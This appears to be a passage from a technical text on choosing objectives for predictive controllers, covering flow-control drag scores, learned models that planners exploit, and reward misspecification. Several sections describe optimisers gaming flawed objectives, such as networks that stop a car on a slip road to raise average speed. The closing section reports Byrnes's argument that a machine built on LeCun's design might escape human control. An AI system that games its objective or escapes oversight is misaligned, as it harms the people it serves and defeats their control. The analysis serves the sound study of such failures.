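where $\tau_w$ is the friction force per square metre of wall. The *friction velocity* $u_\tau$ is a convenient measure of that force, and the mean speed of the flow is around 15 times as high in channels like these. For water between walls 2 cm apart with a mean speed of 28 cm/s, which corresponds to the faster of the two flows in the study, 25 wall units last about 77 milliseconds. On a car at motorway speed, where $u_\tau$ is roughly 1 m/s, they last about 0.4 milliseconds.

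Some earlier strategies optimised the blowing over a horizon close to zero. Bewley and colleagues found that this severely limits what the controller can achieve, probably for much the same reason as with the vehicle whose horizon didn't extend past its stopping distance. Blowing at the wall changes the eddies near it, and that change affects the friction only later.

The delay also makes drag a questionable thing to score, even when less drag is the whole purpose. Here are two invented plans, with the drag in per cent of its uncontrolled value:

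| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum over the horizon | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce friction at the wall directly | 95 | 95 | 95 | 285 | 95 |
| Calm the eddies first | 105 | 100 | 85 | 290 | 60 |

A controller that scores plans by their total drag over three steps picks the first plan. If it scores only the drag at the last step, it picks the plan that calms the eddies, which is much better in the long run. A good terminal cost would also lead it to pick that plan.

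However, scoring only the end of the horizon is risky when the controller replans. The end moves one step later after each step, so the controller may accept high drag again for a benefit it keeps postponing, like the robot that waited forever beside the door. The engineer can reduce this risk by having the controller carry out more of each plan before replanning.

Another option is to penalize the turbulence itself. *Turbulent kinetic energy* is the energy in the irregular part of the motion, and *enstrophy* measures how strongly the fluid rotates, which gives more weight to small eddies. Either may fall before the drag does, so a drop can indicate within a short horizon that a plan is working. But lowering either one does not always lower the drag. Sucking fluid through a wall, for example, can calm the flow near the wall and still increase the friction, because it draws faster fluid towards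 the surface. An engineer who uses turbulent energy as a surrogate still needs to measure the drag.

This controller could not be used directly on a real channel, because it required the velocity everywhere in the flow and repeated simulations of the turbulence for each plan. Bewley and colleagues intended it as a benchmark for what blowing and suction can achieve, which helps engineers judge whether a practical controller falls short because of its actuators or its software.

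There are two reasons to be careful with the 50% figure. First, the flows were slow enough that the laminar state can survive small disturbances once the controller reaches it, which is not true of faster channel flows. Second, there was a lot of friction to remove. The standard formula for laminar friction implies that, at a fixed flow rate, a completely laminar flow would have roughly 58% less drag than the slower of the two turbulent flows and 74% less than the faster one.

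### A drag score that buys a side force

If the objective for controlling the flow past a cylinder includes only drag, the controller may lower the drag by pushing the wake permanently to one side, with the cylinder's jets or rotation close to their limits. This produces a large steady lift, which on a vehicle would be a constant pull to one side.

The usual remedy is to subtract something for lift. Researchers who train wake controllers by reinforcement learning often use a reward of this form:

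$$r=3.205-C_d-k\,|C_l|.$$

The constant 3.205 is the drag coefficient without control, so a controller that has no effect scores about zero. With its sign reversed, the formula can serve as the objective of a predictive controller.

The factor $k$ has to be large enough. In this invented comparison, one controller leaves the flow nearly symmetric and the other bends it:

| Score | Symmetric flow ($C_d=2.95$, $C_l=0.1$) | Bent flow ($C_d=2.80$, $C_l=1.5$) | Preferred |
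|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ (drag only) | 0.255 | 0.405 | Bent |
| $k=0.1$ | 0.245 | 0.255 | Bent |
| $k=0.2$ | 0.235 | 0.105 | Symmetric |

With $k=0.1$, the bent flow still wins, although its side force is more than half its drag. The preference changes at $k=0.15/1.4\approx 0.107$.

The designer can calculate $k$ instead of guessing it. If a fin has to cancel the side force, and the fin produces ten times as much lift as drag, then each unit of side force adds 0.1 units of drag. For fuel use, $k=0.1$ is then correct, and the bent flow is slightly better. If the fin produces five times as much lift as drag, $k$ should be 0.2. Neither value accounts for the load on the structure or the discomfort of passengers. If the structure can only withstand a certain side force, that limit should be a constraint.

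It also matters whether the lift is averaged before or after taking its absolute value. If the lift alternates between +1.5 and −1.5, the absolute value of its average is zero, but the average of its absolute value is 1.5. Using the absolute value of the average therefore penalizes a steady pull but not vibration. Using the average of the absolute value penalizes both, as does using the average of the squared lift, which is 2.25 here.

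The total lift on several cylinders can be zero while each one carries a large load. If one cylinder is pushed up with a force of 1 and another is pushed down with the same force, a score based on total lift is the same as if no force acted on either. This may be acceptable if the cylinders are welded to one frame, since the frame as a whole doesn't move, but the welds still have to bear the load.

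### Steering towards a picture of a calmer flow

Sometimes the task is to stop vortex shedding altogether. Morton, Witherden and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Dynamical Modeling and Control of Unsteady Fluid Flows*, tried this on a simulated cylinder that could rotate, at a Reynolds number of 50. They penalized the flow's distance from a snapshot of a steady flow and didn't include any force in the objective.

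The snapshot came from a simulation at a Reynolds number of 45, just low enough for the wake to be steady. Each snapshot recorded the density, the energy and the momentum in two directions at 128 × 256 points, or 131,072 numbers in all. A neural network $g$ compressed them into a short list of numbers, $c=g(x)$, which a linear model could predict. The controller then minimized

$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert c_t-c_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2+R\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}u_t^2,$$

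where $u_t$ is the cylinder's speed of rotation and $c_{\text{goal}}$ is the compressed snapshot. The horizon of 16 steps covered about one cycle of shedding.

The target in this objective differs slightly from the intended flow. Morton and colleagues acknowledge that flows at the two Reynolds numbers differ qualitatively, so even a steady wake at Reynolds number 50 would probably have a cost above zero. They therefore checked the result with a separate measure, the *residuals*, which show how fast the simulated flow is changing and are zero when it is steady. The residuals and the cost fell together throughout the run. The controller wasn't minimizing the residuals, so this is good evidence that the objective suited this flow.

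The distance is harder to interpret, because the objective gives every compressed number the same weight but training doesn't fix the scale of these numbers. If the network made one of them ten times as large and its decoder divided it by ten, the reconstructed flow would be the same, but the objective would count an error in that number a hundred times as much. Two networks that predict equally well could therefore give the controller different priorities that no engineer chose. Measuring the distance between the decoded flows would avoid this, but the nonlinear decoder would make the optimisation harder.

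The weight $R$ on rotation was around $10^5$, for reasons unrelated to energy. The compressed distances were orders of magnitude larger than the rotation speeds, so a small weight would have had no effect. Morton and colleagues also wanted to discourage rotations too extreme for the model to predict accurately, since a plan based on bad predictions may score well on the objective and still fail. The same penalty can therefore be used to save electricity in one controller and to avoid unreliable predictions in another. If a better model replaces the old one, there is less need to penalize rotation to avoid bad predictions, but the need to save electricity is unchanged.

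The rotation the controller chose was close to 0.4 times the sideways velocity of the fluid at one point in the wake. Morton and colleagues then replaced the predictive controller with that rule, using a single simulated sensor, and it also suppressed the shedding. When they moved the sensor to half or twice the distance behind the cylinder, the rule failed. Vortices drift downstream, so a sensor in the wrong place detects them too early or too late, and the cylinder may then turn in a direction that strengthens the next vortex.

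### Following a chosen lift

Real machines rarely have sensors throughout the flow. In *Deep Model Predictive Control with Online Learning for Complex Physical Systems*, Bieker, Peitz and colleagues (2019) used only the forces on the cylinders, which are fairly easy to measure. They pointed out that the flow in the earlier study was nearly linear, so more standard methods might have controlled it as well, and they moved on to harder flows.

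In their simplest test, one rotating cylinder at a Reynolds number of 100 had to hold its lift at +1, 0 and −1 for 20 s each. A neural network predicted lift and drag from recent measurements, and the controller minimized

$$J=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\left(C_{l,i+1}-C_{l,i+1}^{\text{ref}}\right)^2+0.01\,(u_i-u_{i-1})^2 .$$

The lift followed its reference closely. The model predicted the drag at every step, but the objective didn't include it. Two plans with the same lift and the same changes in rotation therefore get the same score, even if one has twice the drag. This is reasonable for a test of lift tracking. An engineer who wanted to use the controller on a vehicle could add a drag term without training a new network.

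The objective penalizes changes in rotation but not rotation itself. Their general formula includes a term $\alpha u^2$ that penalizes rotation, but here it would keep the lift below its reference, because the cylinder has to keep turning to hold a steady lift. Suppose, for simplicity, that the lift equals the rotation speed $u$ and the reference is 1. The controller then minimizes $(u-1)^2+\alpha u^2$, which gives $u=1/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the lift stays at 0.91 for as long as the controller runs. A penalty on changes avoids this error because it is zero once the rotation is steady, but for the same reason it doesn't penalize fast, steady rotation, however much power that uses.

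Bieker and colleagues also had to keep the controller within the range its model had learned, so they used a hard constraint to limit rotation speeds to between −2 and 2, as in the training data. Unlike the large penalty in the Stanford group's controller, this limit doesn't need retuning when someone changes the other terms. But it restricts only the rotation, so a sequence of permitted actions could still bring the flow to a state that never occurred in the training data.

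Their harder tests used the *fluidic pinball*, three cylinders at the corners of an upstream-pointing triangle. The controller rotated the two rear cylinders, and the lift on each cylinder had to follow its own reference. The objective added up the three squared errors. At a Reynolds number of 100, this worked almost as well as with one cylinder. At 140 the flow is chaotic, and the average error was about ten times as large.

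Part of the problem was that the flow tended to stay in one of two mirror-image patterns. Adding a mirrored copy of the training data reduced the error at 140 by nearly half, but the controller still tracked one cylinder better than another, depending on how the run began. A sum of squared errors doesn't show how the error is divided among the cylinders. The squares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 add up to 0.27, and so do the squares of three errors of 0.3. If each cylinder can tolerate an error of 0.4, only the second result is acceptable. A limit on each error, or a penalty on the largest, would distinguish the two results.

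### Letting a search choose the weights

Choosing weights by hand is difficult for a fluid, because few people know how heavily to penalize one unit of squared lift. Marra, Meilán-Vila and Discetti (2024), in *Self-tuning model predictive control for wake flows*, automated the choice for the fluidic pinball at a Reynolds number of 150, where the flow is chaotic. The controller could rotate all three cylinders, at surface speeds up to the speed of the stream, to reduce the drag and keep the lift steady around zero.

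The controller's own objective was a weighted sum of the squared drag and lift coefficients, the squared rotation speeds of the cylinders and the squared changes in those speeds. With separate weights for each cylinder, there were eight weights to set, plus the horizon. The two rear cylinders could share their weights by symmetry, which left seven numbers to set, including the horizon.

To compare settings, Marra and colleagues ran the controller with each one and computed a second, simpler score from the result:

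$$J_{\text{tune}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(C_{d,j}^2+C_{l,j}^2\right).$$

In the terms of the previous section, $J_{\text{tune}}$ takes the place of the true cost and the weighted sum is a surrogate. Each evaluation takes a complete simulated run, so the search has to make do with few of them. The team used *Bayesian optimization*, which fits a statistical model to the scores found so far. For any untried setting, the model gives an expected score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The search then tries the setting with the highest *expected improvement* on the best score so far, $J_{\text{best}}$:

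$$\mathrm{EI}=(J_{\text{best}}-\mu)\,F(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{J_{\text{best}}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $F$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 10. A setting with an expected score of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. One with an expected score of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.20, so the search tries it next, although it will probably turn out worse. This stops the search from settling too early near the first good setting. In almost all cases it converged in fewer than 30 trials.

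The tuned controller reduced drag by *boat tailing*, turning the rear cylinders to direct the flow inwards and narrow the wake. It steadied the lift by shifting the point at which the oncoming stream divides. The method also worked with noisy sensors. The model needs the rate at which the forces are changing, and subtracting one noisy reading from the next gives a poor estimate, so Marra and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the recent readings instead. With 1% noise, predictions that started from the smoothed values were about as good as those without noise.

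The weak point is $J_{\text{tune}}$. It gives drag and lift equal weights, but the lift term turned out to be about a hundred times smaller than the drag term, so drag determined nearly all of the total. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the drag coefficient is steady at 3 and the lift varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two terms are then 9 and 0.09. Reducing the drag by 1%, to 2.97, lowers the first term by 0.18. $J_{\text{tune}}$ would still fall if the standard deviation of the lift rose by 70%, to 0.51, so the search would accept a trade that few engineers would.

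Part of the imbalance comes from the target of zero drag, which no controller can reach. A squared error gets steeper farther from its target, so a small reduction in drag improves the score much more than the same reduction in lift. Bryson's rule would help if the designer measured drag from a level that the controller could plausibly reach.

The score also covers only one shedding cycle, after the flow has settled. In a chaotic flow, each cycle is different, so some settings will score well by luck, and a search that keeps the best of many trials tends to pick those. Luck doesn't seem to have affected the drag much, since repeated searches gave drag reductions that differed by less than 1.1% either way. But the weights varied between searches, which Marra and colleagues attribute mostly to some weights having little effect on the score. The final weights therefore don't reveal anyone's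 priorities any better than the driving surrogates' weights do.

When the sensors are noisy, the tuning score uses the smoothed forces. Smoothing is sensible for drag, but it also removes rapid changes in lift. If some of those changes are real vibration rather than noise, neither the controller nor the search will count them.

### The energy spent on actuation

$J_{\text{tune}}$ contains no term for the power that the motors use. The controller's own objective penalizes rotation, but the search can set that penalty to whatever value gives the best drag and lift. A setting that runs the motors hard to reduce drag a little will therefore score better than one that reduces drag slightly less but uses a fraction of the power.

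To find out whether a controller saves energy, the engineer has to compare like with like. Dividing the actuation power per metre of cylinder, $P$, by $\tfrac12\rho U^3D$ gives a power coefficient $C_P$ on the same scale as $C_d$. If the motors have efficiency $\eta$, the controller saves energy only when

$$C_{d,\text{before}}-C_{d,\text{after}}>\frac{C_P}{\eta}.$$

A rough estimate for a rotating cylinder comes from the exact solution for one that spins in still fluid. The friction on its surface then takes a power of $4\pi\mu b^2$ per metre, where $\mu$ is the viscosity and $b$ the surface speed. In the scaled form this is

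$$C_P=\frac{8\pi}{\mathrm{Re}}\left(\frac{b}{U}\right)^2 .$$

At a Reynolds number of 150 and a surface speed equal to that of the stream, $C_P$ is 0.17, or 0.34 for two rear cylinders at full speed. If the uncontrolled drag coefficient were 3, the controller would have to reduce drag by more than 11% to save any power, or by more than 16% if its motors were 70% efficient. The layer of fluid dragged along by the surface is usually thinner in a stream than in still fluid, so the true power is probably higher. The formula doesn't apply to turbulent flow, so it can't be used for a car.

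This estimate also implies a value for the weight on rotation. Near a drag coefficient of 3, reducing $C_d$ by a small amount reduces $C_d^2$ by six times that amount. If squared drag has a weight of 1, the weight on squared surface speed should therefore be about $6\times0.17=1.0$ to represent the energy used by an ideal motor. The search by Marra and colleagues could choose drag weights from 0.1 to 5 and rotation weights from 0.1 to 10. The ratio of rotation weight to drag weight could therefore be anywhere from 0.02 to 100, and the tuning score did not favour the ratio that would save the most energy.

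For jets, squaring the action has the wrong shape. The kinetic energy that a jet carries away each second grows with the cube of its speed, because a faster jet moves more fluid and gives more energy to each kilogram. Take a channel with a mean speed of $15\,u_\tau$, where half of the wall blows at speed $v$ and the other half sucks. Relative to the power that pumps the fluid along the channel, the jets use at least

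$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\rho v^3}{\rho u_\tau^2\cdot 15\,u_\tau}=\frac{1}{60}\left(\frac{v}{u_\tau}\right)^3 .$$

At $v=u_\tau$ the jets use 1.7% of the uncontrolled pumping power, which is small compared with the saving from a large reduction in drag. At $v=3u_\tau$ they use 45%. A controller that halved the drag with these faster jets would save only 5% of the pumping power overall, and with blowers of 80% efficiency it would use 6% more power than no control. A squared penalty that matches the jet power at the lower speed is only nine times as large at the higher speed, although the jets use 27 times the power.

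None of the learned models above predicts the torque on the cylinders, so their controllers have to approximate the power a plan would use, for example with the squared speed. The tuning score can include the actual power because it is calculated after each run. On a real machine, an engineer can measure the electricity that the actuators draw, add it to the score alongside the drag, and search for the penalty on rotation that gives the largest net saving.

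## When the model is learned: plans that exploit its errors

The controllers for the rotating cylinders planned with models fitted to data, so their designers had to limit the rotation to the range where those models were reliable. Any controller with a learned model needs a similar precaution. The optimiser looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and a bad plan can have a low predicted cost if the model is wrong about its outcome. Choosing such a plan is called *model exploitation*.

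### The best of a thousand predictions

Suppose a controller compares $N$ plans that are all equally good, with a true cost of $c$. Each predicted cost has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The predictions are right on average, but the controller picks the lowest one, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j \hat J_j\big]=c-\sigma\,m_N,$$

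where $m_N$ is the expected largest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Number of plans $N$ | $m_N$ | Predicted cost of the chosen plan if $c=10$ and $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

The more plans the controller compares, the less its prediction for the chosen plan can be trusted. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The resulting error grows slowly, reaching only 4.9 standard deviations for a million plans, and it is smaller in practice because similar plans have similar errors. Still, a test on recorded drives can make a model look better than it will be in use, because those drives were not chosen for their low predicted cost.

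This does no harm when all the plans are equally good. But suppose nine plans in ten are familiar, with a true cost of 10 and an error of 0.5. The tenth is a strange manoeuvre with a true cost of 12, and its error is 2 because the training data contain little like it.

| Number of plans | How often a strange plan wins | Average true cost of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10.2 |
| 100 | 42% | 10.8 |
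| 1,000 | 97% | 11.9 |

Searching a hundred times as many plans makes the result worse. When the controller searches 1,000 plans, the predicted cost is about 7, but the actual cost is about 12.

The same problem affects constraints. If 1,000 plans all pass a person at just under the minimum distance, about ten of them will satisfy a 1% chance constraint by luck. If passing close saves time, the controller will probably pick one of those ten.

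### Costs for states that cannot exist

A model can also predict a state that never occurs in reality, and it is then unclear what cost to assign it. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows the problem with a simple video game in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10 and a bullseye earns 20. The learned model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around the same position in the current image. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below a target, the model predicts a garbled explosion.

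The obvious reward function checks for a proper explosion. It is correct in every state the game can reach, but it gives no reward for the garbled explosion that the learned model predicts. A plan that fires and hits a target therefore scores worse than one that never fires.

Talvitie's remedy is to run the game and the model side by side with the same actions, and to train the reward function to give each predicted image the reward that the game actually paid at that moment. He proves that the error in a plan's predicted value is then at most

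$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|,$$

where $s_t$ is the real state, $z_t$ the predicted one, $R$ the real reward, $\hat R$ the trained one and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The proof assumes a deterministic game and simulated actions that don't depend on the state. The bound contains no term for the accuracy of the images, so a model can predict nonsense and still be good for planning if the rewards come out right.

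In the experiment with the small patch, planning failed with the "perfect" reward function and did poorly with one trained only on real images. With a reward function trained on predicted images, planning did about as well as it did with a perfect model, provided the dynamics model had also been trained on its own predictions. But this reward function is tailored to one flawed model. Like the surrogate costs for driving, it no longer describes the task, and an engineer who improves the model has to retrain the reward function.

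Talvitie's planner missed a reward that it should have counted. A planner can also miss a penalty, which is more dangerous. Suppose a robot moves 20 cm per predicted step, and the cost penalizes being within 5 cm of a thin partition. If the training data contain no collisions, the model may predict that the robot passes through the partition, from 10 cm in front of it to 10 cm behind it. No predicted state incurs the penalty, and the prediction puts the robot closer to its goal. The person who wrote the cost never considered that the robot might pass through the partition between steps, because a real robot can't.

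### A more accurate model that controls worse

A more accurate model can still be unsafe, because engineers usually measure accuracy as an average over recorded data. Suppose one model of a delivery robot's braking is wrong by 10 cm everywhere, while another is exact 99% of the time but wrong by 50 cm on the wet floor beside a loading dock. Their mean squared errors are 0.01 m² and 0.0025 m², so the second looks four times better. If the robot has to stop 30 cm from the edge of the dock, only the first model is safe.

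Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train the model to predict the next state but judge it by how well the controller performs, which is a different objective. The team compared prediction quality and reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Better predictions tended to go with higher reward when prediction quality was measured on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data covering the whole range of states.

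They also showed that a small change to a model can make the controller much worse. They started with a cart model that let the controller earn a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They then searched for small changes to the model's last layer, which held about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without worsening the predictions. The reward fell to 98 while the prediction score improved slightly, so the usual test of accuracy would have ranked the altered model above the original. This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

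Giving more weight to data near the best trajectory helped when data were scarce. But this requires knowing the best trajectory beforehand. Performance also fell when the data were too close to that trajectory, because the cart then strayed into states the model hadn't learned.

With predictive control, an engineer can change the objective without retraining the model, but the same study found a limit to this advantage. When the team changed the position where the cart had to balance, performance dropped as the new position got farther from those in the training data. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly describes the mismatch as often acceptable for a single task but critical once the environment changes. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023),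 a survey of proposed solutions, still described the best way to train a model as unresolved.

More recent evidence is more encouraging, at least for simple tasks. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict what a robot's cameras will show. For simple reaching tasks, models with lower prediction error also tended to produce better plans. But when the arm had to move around a kitchen appliance, the relationship was weak, and a model with 300 million parameters outperformed one with a billion.

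Zholus and colleagues traced this to training on predictions only two steps long. When they used ten-step predictions in the last phase, more training reliably improved results on this task too. They also raised the image resolution, so the longer predictions may not explain all of the improvement. Still, prediction error seems to be a useful guide when engineers measure it over the same horizon and with the same distance measure as the planner.

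### Keeping the search away from the errors

One way to find out where a model is unreliable is to train several networks on the same data, each with a different random start. Such an *ensemble* tends to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. The controller can then add a penalty for disagreement,

$$J=\bar J+k\,s,$$

where $\bar J$ is the average of the predicted costs, $s$ their standard deviation and $k$ a weight.

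Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 plans, the disagreement $s$ equals the true size of the error. The best familiar plan then scores about $8.4+0.5k$ and the best strange one about $7.0+2k$, so $k$ must be at least 0.9 for the familiar plan to win on average. With 100,000 plans, $k$ must be about 2.4. An engineer who installs a faster computer to compare more plans may therefore need a larger penalty.

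The penalty fails when all the networks make the same mistake. If none of them has data from an icy floor, they may all predict good grip, leaving the penalty close to zero where it is most needed. Lambert and colleagues found that even ensembles of networks that predict a range of outcomes eventually overfitted their data. A large $k$ can also make the controller too conservative. Thomas and colleagues' walking robots did better with the average prediction than with the worst one.

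Another precaution is to keep plans close to the training data. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), an earlier Meta project, limits a robot arm's hand to about 13 cm of movement per action because the model had seen few larger movements. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a classifier to tell real transitions from predicted ones. The model learns to make its predictions harder to distinguish from real transitions, and the controller learns to avoid states where the classifier can still tell them apart.

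As with the rotating cylinders, a series of permitted actions can still lead to an unfamiliar state. Staying close to the data also rules out good solutions that nobody has recorded, and the data may include behaviour that the robot's owners don't want.

Replanning is the easiest remedy because a predictive controller already does it. Nagabandi and Kahn (2017) relied on it in *Model-based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics* to steer a six-legged robot 10 cm long, using a model trained on 17 minutes of random movement. At each step, the controller drew random action sequences and picked the best one.

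New measurements correct the robot's estimated position but not its model. If the model overestimates grip on ice, each new plan repeats the mistake, and the robot can slide off the road even while replanning ten times a second. Nagabandi and Kahn also needed a fairly short horizon, because model errors built up when the controller looked too far ahead, and a simulated runner did worse. A short horizon conflicts with the need to look at least a stopping distance ahead. Even with a good horizon, their controllers performed substantially worse than model-free controllers trained on thousands of times more experience.

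### Correcting the cost where the model has failed before

McKinnon and Schoellig (2020), in *Context-aware Cost Shaping to Reduce the Impact of Model Error*, leave the errors in the model and adjust the cost instead. Their method suits a robot that drives the same route again and again. At each point, the computer compares the cost that the controller predicted with the cost that the robot then incurred. It learns the difference $\delta$ as a function of speed $v$, separately for each part of the route, and the controller minimizes

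$$\Phi(x_N)+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\big[\ell(x_i,u_i)+\delta(v_i^2)\big].$$

Suppose the model predicts a cost of 50 for driving fast over a bumpy stretch and 60 for driving slowly, but the true costs are 90 and 65. The controller drives fast at first. Once it has learned to add 40 to the predicted cost at high speed and 5 at low speed, it slows down, even though it still can't predict the bumps.

The team tested this on a Clearpath Grizzly, a large four-wheeled robot, over six laps of a 73 m outdoor course with a bumpy section and a sharp turn. Updating the dynamics model alone didn't reduce the total cost of a lap. Correcting the cost reduced that total within three laps, and doing both reduced it within one. The errors in predicted speed and turn rate also fell by about half, because the robot drove in a way the model could predict.

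In another test, the team loaded the robot with 133 kg of gravel on some laps. The method compares recent errors with those from earlier laps and gives more weight to laps on which the robot behaved similarly. This weighting lowered the cost, but only after the robot had driven at least one lap in each condition.

The method can add a high cost only after the robot has incurred it, so it is useful for bumps but not for cliffs. It also needs a repeated route, a reasonable initial model and an engineer who correctly guesses that speed causes the prediction errors. Because $\delta$ measures the error in the predicted value of the written cost, the corrected cost will still omit broken eggs in the cargo if the written cost omits them.

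### Stronger optimisers and flawed objectives

A perfect model would have no errors to exploit, but it would not fix a bad objective. In the off-road test, for example, the cost was a more likely cause of the problem than the model. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens under a bad objective as the optimiser improves. They trained networks by reinforcement learning on nine flawed rewards and scored the results with the rewards they considered true. The tasks were controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a simulated patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

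Some of the flawed rewards weighted the right concerns incorrectly. Others measured a concern by the wrong quantity or in only part of the system. In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size as the behaviour changed.

The clearest case is a self-driving car joining a motorway. The true reward penalized commuting time, while the flawed one rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car permanently on the slip road, which kept the other traffic from slowing down. In an invented example, 20 cars average 25 m/s when the car merges. When it stops, the other 19 drive at 30 m/s and the average over all 20 rises to 28.5 m/s, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

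A designer could easily have missed this in tests with a small network. In most cases, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, even under the networks that exploited the difference. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad behaviour automatically by comparing a network's actions with a trusted network's. The detector that did best on the pandemic task scored 88%, where 50% is chance, but it scored only 57% on one of the traffic tasks.

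The other four flawed rewards did not cause that kind of damage. One of them, in Riverraid, rewarded survival and penalized shooting. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points, although some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which is model exploitation in a hand-written simulator.

A predictive controller doesn't train this way, but it could cross a similar threshold. With more samples or a longer horizon, it may for the first time find a plan like stopping on the slip road. The study didn't test this.

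A more recent theoretical treatment, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), concerns AI systems trained on people's judgements, but its mathematics resembles the sampling controllers'. It writes the flawed reward as

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is true acceptability, $s$ a feature that the data happen to reward, and $\alpha$ the share of the reward that is right. With $\alpha=0.7$, an option with $q=0.9$ and $s=0$ scores 0.63, and one with $q=0.6$ and $s=1$ scores 0.72. If each option gets a weight of $\exp(r/\lambda)$, as in MPPI, the worse option gets 52% of the total at $\lambda=1$ and practically all of it at $\lambda=0.01$. Average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.60. A weak optimiser hides the flaw because it hardly distinguishes between the two options.

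### Planning towards a photograph

Some of the newest robot planners don't need a separate objective written for each task. The user supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the controller searches for actions that make the camera image match it. *V-JEPA 2* and *RoboJEPA* both work this way. Both are named after the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), a type of network that predicts a compressed description of future images instead of their pixels.

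An encoder turns the goal photograph into a list of features $z_g$, and the model predicts the features $\hat z_{t+H}$ that the camera image will have after $H$ actions. The controller minimizes

$$J=\lVert \hat z_{t+H}-z_g\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences. It samples action sequences and concentrates the next round of samples around the best ones.

In *V-JEPA 2*, the model learned the effect of actions from about 62 hours of robot video. It brought the arm's hand within 4 cm of its target in two laboratories that weren't in the data. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, it needed photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. Zholus and colleagues used 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot and only one photograph. Their largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and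 placing it. Planning took several seconds, even on multiple graphics processors.

Better models helped. With models of fewer than 2 billion parameters, the robot often opened its gripper by accident and dropped the object, although the objective was the same. But the objective scores only the last predicted image. In predictive control terms, it has a terminal cost and no stage cost, so what happens along the way affects the score only if it is still visible in that image.

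Visible damage may add very little to the cost. *V-JEPA 2* divides each image into 256 patches. As a rough illustration, suppose each patch that differs from the photograph adds 1 to the cost. A plan that puts the arm in exactly the right place but knocks over a glass covering three patches has a cost of 3. A plan that leaves the glass standing but stops a little short, so that ten patches of the arm are wrong, has a cost of 10. The controller therefore chooses the first plan. If the glass falls out of the picture, the damage to it adds nothing to the cost.

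A photograph also doesn't show force or temperature, so it can't specify how hard to grip an egg. It includes details that nobody meant to specify, such as the light at that time of day or a person in the background.

If the learned features leave something out, the objective leaves it out too. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, point out that training a network to predict its own features doesn't explicitly encourage it to keep the information that control needs. They added two training goals, one of which is to infer the action that led from one state to the next. Their model succeeded in 98% of attempts at a benchmark in which the robot pushes an object into place.

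Distance to the photograph is also a poor measure of progress when the arm first has to move away from its goal. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the performance of planners that minimize this distance as "promising yet still limited". A learned value function, which estimates the remaining cost, can replace the distance. It handles detours better if the estimate is good, but that estimate covers only how hard the photograph is to reach, so it also leaves out the broken glass.

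An engineer could add a penalty for damage at every predicted step. The controller would then have to recognise damage from the compressed features, probably with another trained network, and the search would favour plans whose damage that network fails to detect. A safety filter that measures distances with its own sensors avoids this problem for collisions, but not for damage to the egg.

### LeCun's guardrails and Byrnes's objection

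The idea behind these planners comes largely from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in 2022. According to *VJEPA* (2026), which builds on the proposal, LeCun wants machines to learn to predict the world at several levels of detail and over several timescales, and to use those predictions to plan through predictive control.

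In LeCun's design, the machine chooses actions by minimizing a cost with two parts. People build in the *intrinsic cost* (the stage cost), which the machine cannot change, and a trainable *critic* (the terminal cost) predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun has since argued that such machines would be safer than chatbots because designers could add guardrails to the objective, such as a cost for hurting people, and the machine would have to satisfy them in everything it does.

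Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2023 essay that the design's safety depends on the intrinsic cost, and that nobody knows how to write it. LeCun's paper suggests what it might contain but doesn't give a working definition of, say, kindness. Byrnes argued that a capable machine built on those suggestions would probably not care about human welfare and would have reasons to escape human control. He left open the possibility of making the design safe, but said this depends on an unsolved technical problem.

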